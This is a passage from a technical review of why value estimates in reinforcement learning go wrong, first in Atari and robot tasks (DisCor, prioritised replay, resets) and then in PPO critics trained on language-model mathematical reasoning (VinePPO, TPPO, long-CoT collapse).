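
Here $k$ counts the rounds of training, $y$ is the bootstrapped target, and $a'$ is the action with the highest predicted value in the next state. The estimate is the current gap to the target plus the discounted error estimate of the next state. Kumar and colleagues prove that, after enough training, this sum plus a correction for how far past policies were from optimal is at least as large as the true distance to the optimal Q-value. Each transition in the replay buffer then gets the weight

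$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta_{k-1}(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$ and a discount of 0.99, an estimated error of 0 in the next state gives a relative weight of 1, an error of 1 gives 0.37, and an error of 3 gives 0.05. A transition that ends the episode has no next state, so it gets full weight.

On ten robot-arm tasks learned together, DisCor had a 50% higher success rate than soft actor-critic without the weights, and it made progress on seven tasks instead of three. It also usually learned faster and scored higher than a DQN on Pong, Breakout and Asterix. In small tasks where the researchers could calculate the optimal values, the value error fell more steadily with DisCor, and a version that used the true errors instead of the estimates did somewhat better. The Atari results are scores, so they don't show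 in which part of the game the network's predictions improved.

The error network also learns by bootstrapping, so it may be slow to detect errors in early states. In *Regret Minimization Experience Replay in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced it with a count of the steps left until the end of the episode. In a grid world, they found that a DQN's targets were more accurate close to the goal. Their method, ReMERT, gives more weight to transitions near the end and to those that the current policy is likely to produce. It scored between 5% and 22% more than their own DQN in five Atari games, although the spread between runs was often larger than the gain.

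The count of remaining steps is useful only if a given state occurs at a similar distance from the end in every episode. ReMERT brought little improvement on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose episodes end only at a time limit. Liu and colleagues did not apply it to robot tasks with randomly placed goals, where the same state can be near the end of one episode and far from the end of another.

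Favoring accurate targets can also slow learning. In another of their examples, the agent can stop at any of several states for a reward of 2, or continue for a reward of 1 and the chance to stop later. The best policy is to continue as long as possible. DisCor gives more weight to stopping because those targets are exact, so it takes longer to find the best policy than training with equal weights does.

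Prioritised replay, which samples transitions with larger TD errors more often, has mixed effects. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end, and an agent that stepped left or right at random. Uniform sampling mostly drew early states, where the agent spent most of its time. Prioritised sampling concentrated first on states near the reward and then on earlier ones, which sped up learning when every state had its own stored value. With a neural network the gain was smaller, and the simplest version of prioritised replay made the error rise early in training. Panahi and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on the rewarding transition so often that its predictions for nearby states rose too far. When the agent also had to learn which way to go,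 no prioritised version did better than uniform sampling.

### Random resets and the spread of value

Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, directly tracked how value spreads backward. Their agent moved at random on a 120 by 120 grid, with a goal 40 moves from the start, and stored a separate value for each square and action, initially zero. They recorded the shortest distance from the start to any square with a nonzero value. This distance begins at 40 and falls as value spreads back from the goal.

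At each step, the agent also had a fixed probability of being sent back to the start, keeping everything it had learned. More frequent resets spread value further per completed episode, because the journeys that reached the goal were shorter and more direct. But very frequent resets often sent the agent back before it could reach the goal, so it completed fewer episodes. It learned fastest when resets were moderately frequent.

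The measure shows how far value has spread, but not how accurate the estimates are. With the study's learning rate of 0.0001, the first update next to the goal gives a value of 0.0001, and the first update one square further back gives about 0.00000001, while the true values are close to 1. Estimates this small can still point the agent in the right direction.

Resets also helped a DQN learn to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, but for a different reason. Zhou and colleagues had extended the valley to make the goal hard to find, and resets helped the agent find it more often. Resets didn't help in the standard valley, or with a penalty at every step.

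Resets to the start reduce coverage of late states. In the ten-state chain, a reset probability of 0.2 per step gives exactly the visit counts in the table, with 134 of 1,000 attempts reaching state 10.

### When failure does not show which early decision was wrong

Even an idealised learner may fail to learn the values of the first states despite visiting them often. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025), in *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an algorithm that starts with a set of possible value functions and, after each episode, discards those that violate the Bellman equation in the states it just visited.

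The task combines $K$ independent logic puzzles into one. The agent must first make one crucial yes-or-no decision for each puzzle and then fill in the rest, and it succeeds only if it solves all of them. A failed attempt has a value of 0, which does not reveal which early decisions were wrong. Pinon and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at least $2^{K-1}$ attempts on average, or more than 500,000 for 20 puzzles. A conventional logic solver avoids this exponential growth because it can exploit the puzzles' independence.

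The proof assumes that the algorithm's initial knowledge does not favour the right decisions, that the puzzles are unrelated, and that success is the only reward. In Breakout, every brick earns a reward, so an agent gets feedback on its early play long before the game ends, and this obstacle should matter much less.

### Amidar from unfamiliar positions

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens outside an agent's usual experience, using a rebuilt version of Amidar whose board can be changed. The player earns a reward the first time it crosses each line segment, and touching any of five enemies ends the episode. The main agent was a DQN with the double and dueling improvements and prioritised replay, trained for about 50 million actions. The researchers compared it with copies saved earlier in training,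 agents with smaller networks, and agents that began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions.

They put the agents into two kinds of unfamiliar state. The agent could in principle have reached states of one kind by playing differently:

- positions from games played by four people;
- positions from games played by other trained agents;
- positions after the agent's own play followed by 10 or 20 random actions.

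The researchers took these positions at nine points between step 100 and step 900. They made the other kind, which normal play could never produce, by changing the board before the game began. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already crossed, or put the player in a random place.

In normal games, the agent's value errors were small and were positive about as often as negative. In every unfamiliar condition, it overestimated the values, and the overestimates were larger on the changed boards. Conditions with larger overestimates also had lower scores. In one example, marking one segment as crossed cut the reward to about a tenth, although it left the player closer to finishing the level. With marked segments or a random starting place, the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing any segments.

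The low scores on most of the changed boards were not due to those boards being much harder. Agents trained on four of the five kinds earned 74% to 94% of the main agent's normal score, including 90% with random starting places and 77% with marked segments. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%. Practice with varied positions helped the most. The agent trained with 50 random opening actions earned almost twice as much as the main agent from the human positions and on all the changed boards. Training for longer slightly reduced scores in unfamiliar states.

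These results support the coverage argument, but the largest overestimates came from changed opening positions. The errors therefore depend on how unfamiliar a state is rather than how late it occurs. Late states are at risk because they are usually less familiar.

### Replay diversity and unseen starts

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied coverage by changing how long agents kept exploring. They trained DQNs to find a goal in a small grid of four rooms, always from the same 40 starting situations. The share of random actions fell to its minimum over the first 50,000 steps in one group and over all 500,000 in another, with three groups in between. The replay buffer kept every transition.

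All groups of agents had about the same average score from the starting places used in training. But the agents that explored for longer acted optimally in more of the states they could have reached, and scored higher from 40 new starting places in the same layouts. They also did better in layouts with different doorways, which they could not have reached during training.

The researchers then sampled training data evenly over all recorded combinations of state and action, regardless of how often each had occurred. Test scores kept rising with this method, whereas with ordinary sampling they began to fall after 500,000 steps, when exploration had ended and repetitive transitions were filling the buffer. Weltevrede and colleagues measured scores, not value errors, but the comparison shows that rare transitions already in the buffer can be worth replaying more often.

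### Separating the two causes in one agent

Late states tend to be both close to the end of an episode and rarely visited, so a plot of value error against episode time is not enough to separate the two effects. An experimenter can separate them by freezing the agent's policy and retraining only the value estimates on games played with that policy.

| Test | Errors from bootstrapping | Errors from thin coverage |
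|---|---|---|
| Train longer on the same data | Shrink from the end backwards if value is still spreading | Remain |
| Use 64-step returns on the same data | Shrink, mostly in states far from the end | Change little |
| Add runs that start from saved late states | Change little | Shrink in the late states |
| Compare states equally far from the end | Similar in common and rare states | Larger in rare states |

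Whether predictions are too high or too low also helps identify the cause of the error. If rewards are positive and predictions start near zero, early predictions stay too low until value has spread back from later states. The Amidar agent's predictions for unfamiliar states were instead too high. The direction of the error is weaker evidence for a DQN, because the maximum in its target can also push up predictions in familiar states.

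If the errors come from bootstrapping, the natural remedies are longer returns or weights that favour reliable targets. Random resets can also help when the only reward is far from the start. If the errors come from poor coverage, the agent needs more varied starts, such as random opening actions or saved late states like those in the Memento experiment. Reweighting can help with rare transitions but not with ones missing from the data, and resets to the start would make the shortage worse.

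The Breakout loop occurs late in the game by step count, but it may be thousands of steps from the end. An agent stuck in it fills the replay buffer with nearly identical screens, so if its predictions there are too high, lack of data is an unlikely cause. DisCor's error estimate could detect the problem because it adds up the small TD errors along the loop. But every transition in the loop would get the same low weight, and none would have an accurate target to start the correction from. Longer returns are more promising because they reduce the target itself.

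## Do critics trained on language-model reasoning also fail late in the sequence?

Longer returns reduce the errors that bootstrapping sustains. When a language model learns through reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, its critic often trains on the longest possible return, the final result. In that case, any remaining errors must have a cause other than bootstrapping.

An episode in this setting is one written answer. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, usually without discounting. The true value of a state is therefore the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from there. PPO's critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a value instead of the next token.

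The critic's training target depends on a setting called $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the target for every state in an answer is that answer's final reward. A smaller $\lambda$ mixes in the critic's own predictions for later states, which reintroduces bootstrapping.

### Error by reasoning step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (*VinePPO*, 2025; first posted in 2024) measured how a critic's error changes over an answer. They used DeepSeekMath, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and MATH, a set of high school competition problems. They split each answer into reasoning steps and estimated the true value at each step from 256 continuations, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They trained the critic with $\lambda = 1$.

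The critic's mean absolute error grew as the reasoning progressed. VinePPO, the method proposed in the study, has no critic and estimates each value by averaging the outcomes of a few new continuations, nine by default. Its error fell towards the end of the answer. For a true value $p$, the variance of this average is $p(1-p)/9$, which shrinks to zero as success or failure becomes certain.

By the usual measure, the critic looked healthy. Explained variance compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values $v$ around their mean $\bar v$:

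$$1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat v)^2}{\sum (v - \bar v)^2}$$

The critic scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks, where 1 is perfect. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same state, the critic picked the best one at close to the chance rate of 20% for most of training.

Both results are possible because problems differ so much in difficulty. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 between problems and 0.15 within one answer. A critic that predicts only each problem's average explains 88% of the variance ($0.16/(0.16+0.0225)$) but cannot rank two possible next steps.

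The errors also slowed training. VinePPO changes only PPO's value estimates, and with it the 7-billion-parameter model passed PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer updates and about a third less time.

### Memorisation or flat predictions?

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic memorises early steps, which resemble its training data, and fails to generalise to the more varied later ones. This is a form of the coverage argument, since the critic was trained on each problem's opening 64 times but on most late texts only once.

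The VinePPO paper did not directly test whether memorisation helps the critic on early steps. The closest evidence comes from runs that sampled more varied answers. VinePPO learned faster with more variety, while PPO did not benefit and broke down at the highest setting. Those runs measured test scores, not value errors by position. A direct test would compare the critic's errors on training problems and new ones. If memorisation helps on early steps, the critic's advantage on those steps should disappear on new problems.

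Late errors can also grow without memorisation. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout. The prediction is right at the start, but by the end the true value is 0 or 1, so the error is 0.5.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that critics do tend to be flat in this way. True values often jumped between neighbouring points of an answer while the critic's predictions hardly moved. As training went on, the critic got better at telling successful answers from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer.

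They relate this to the training loss. If every state in an answer of $T$ tokens has the same target $R$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

Here $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction for the answer. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. This penalty alone cannot explain the flatness, because the true values still give the lowest loss over enough answers. The network must also have trouble separating neighbouring states. Li and colleagues found that it does, since states one token apart produce nearly the same update.

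Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, with a fourth at 95% in long answers. The squared error in the shape of the value curve fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. Some of this drop may come from differences between the trained policies, since each critic was compared with its own policy's values. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With three randomly placed points, the smaller model scored only 36.6%, so using fewer points is not enough by itself.

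Adding the late point raised the smaller model's score from 44.1% to 45.6% and cut repetition from 18.3% to 1.1%.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bringing Value Models Back* that larger critics do not solve the problem. They froze a policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its values. The error was similar at every size and varied sharply between training runs. In a ranking test, a standard critic chose the best of two, four and eight next passages in 60%, 39% and 20% of cases, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% by chance. A critic that reasoned in writing before scoring chose correctly in 71%, 49% and 33% of cases.

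Shan and colleagues also tested the critics on less familiar problems, which gives some evidence about memorisation. The standard critic's squared error nearly doubled from 0.067 to 0.131 on one easier set but was only 0.052 on a harder one, so unfamiliarity alone does not determine the error. The values of very hard problems may be predictable because nearly every attempt fails. The results are not broken down by position in the sequence, so they do not show what causes the late errors.

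Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) suggest in *Le Critique* that late values may be easier to predict than early ones in Sudoku, because a critic only has to check a nearly full grid late in the sequence but must judge early on whether a partial grid can still lead to a solution. They did not measure this.

### Errors at the start of long answers

In another common set-up, the largest errors came early in the sequence. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter model whose answers became much shorter and worse soon after PPO training began, and traced this to two problems with the critic.

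The critic started as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. Such a network gives unfinished text a low score, so the critic's early predictions were too low and rose as the answer got longer. PPO credits each token with the rises in predicted value that follow it, so early tokens looked better than they were. The policy learned to favour them and to write shorter answers.

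The second problem was setting $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default. With this setting, the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the target for a token 100 places before the end, and practically none for a token 1,000 places before it. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions, so correct values must spread backwards over many updates.

Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy, then used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and $\lambda < 1$ for the policy. The score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. With the same $\lambda$ for both, it was 29.4%. *VAPO* (2025) uses both the critic pretraining and the separate $\lambda$ settings to reduce value bias over long sequences.

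These early errors do not contradict the late ones in *VinePPO*. *VinePPO* trained its critic with $\lambda = 1$ and based the reward on checking the answer, so the critic had no reward model to copy.

*EasyPPO* (2026) identifies the handling of answers that reach the length limit as a source of unstable critics. It removes these answers from the policy's training data but keeps them in the critic's, which would otherwise lose many of its training states from late in the sequence.

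### Predicting whether the value rises or falls

Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) tested in *TPPO* whether a critic's predictions move in the same direction as the true value. At five stages of training, they took eight answers to each of 64 problems and estimated the true value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations from each point. The standard critic matched the direction of change between neighbouring points in 50.3% of cases at the first stage and 45.9% at the last. When the model wrongly claimed in one answer that $x=0$ was the only solution, the true value fell by 0.99 but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

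Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test, because a difference of one success in 128 continuations counts as a change. The figures also combine all positions, so they do not show that the direction of change is harder to predict late in an answer.

Wang and colleagues designed a different critic around the way probabilities change with new evidence. Let $V_t$ be the probability of success before token $a_t$. Its odds are $V_t/(1-V_t)$, and Bayes' rule gives

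$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

The last term compares how likely the token is in continuations that succeed with how likely it is in those that fail. If the value is 0.5 and the token is three times as likely in successful continuations, the odds of success rise from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75.

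The new critic copies this structure. It outputs one number $f(s_i)$ per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training still uses only the final outcome, so the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true ratios. An ordinary critic could represent the same values but would learn them differently. Here, an output of zero leaves the prediction unchanged, and an output at one token carries over to all later tokens.

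Small errors also accumulate. A bias of 0.0005 per token adds up to 4 over 8,000 tokens, enough to turn a prediction of 50% into 98%. This may be one reason the new critic's error still grew towards the end of AIME answers, although it stayed below the standard critic's at every measured point.

### A small gain in accuracy, a large gain in scores

With the policy fixed, the cumulative critic correctly predicted the direction of change in 52.7% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. In full training, however, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

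Part of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. Both critics in the fixed-policy test used cross-entropy, a loss for predicting probabilities, while standard PPO in the benchmark comparison used squared error. Switching PPO to cross-entropy improved it, though by less than the full method did. The switch also limits predictions to between 0 and 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) includes a limit on the critic's range among the changes that made PPO match or beat methods without a critic.

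PPO also used the value estimate itself more directly than its direction of change in these runs. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of a token is $R - \hat V_t$, so the size of the value error matters even when the direction score barely changes. Small improvements can compound, because a better update changes the policy and the data for the next update. The gap in direction accuracy was about zero at the first stage of full training and between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the later stages.

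Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of the advantage was correct more often, by 15 to 20 points at the last four stages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test penalizes critics when outcomes are certain. If an answer is correct and all 128 continuations succeed, the reference advantage is exactly 0. A critic's advantage is almost never exactly 0, so the test counts a mismatch even when the prediction is good. A critic therefore scores lower if its policy's outcomes are more often certain. The share of neighbouring points with different measured values is a rough guide to how often outcomes were still uncertain, and the last column below shows how much higher that share was for TPPO.

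| Policy updates | Gain in advantage sign accuracy (points) | Difference in share of changed values (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The columns nearly match, so most of this gain probably reflects a difference between the policies, not between the critics.

Less noisy policy updates are a more likely reason for the higher scores. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that with $\lambda = 1$, an inaccurate critic leaves the average policy update unchanged but can make individual updates noisier. Li and colleagues point out that PPO's repeated, clipped updates weaken the guarantee that the average is unchanged. TPPO's updates were smaller and its policy kept more of its randomness, but these measurements do not separate the effect of better value estimates from that of a more stable loss.

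### What carries over from Atari

A PPO critic's target has no maximum over actions, unlike a DQN's. With $\lambda = 1$, the target also doesn't bootstrap from the critic's own estimates, so errors in those estimates cannot feed back into the target and persist as they can in the Breakout loop.

The training loss can still hide errors, but for a different reason. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so if the true value is 0.5, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of 0.25. An error of 0.1 in the prediction raises this only to 0.26.

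States never repeat within a language model's response, because every token makes the text longer. Even if the model writes the same sentence repeatedly, the critic's input is different each time, so a search for exactly repeated states would find nothing. The critic's input also contains the length of the answer so far, a measure of elapsed time that a Breakout agent lacks.

Critics trained on language-model reasoning also have little data from late in the sequence, and the shortage is worse than in games such as Breakout. Late screens from different Breakout games can look much alike, but two long answers to the same problem rarely share more than their opening. Late values are technically easier to check than in most games, because an experimenter can restore a state by feeding the text back into the model. However, checking a ten-step answer with 256 continuations per step requires 2,560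 continuations.
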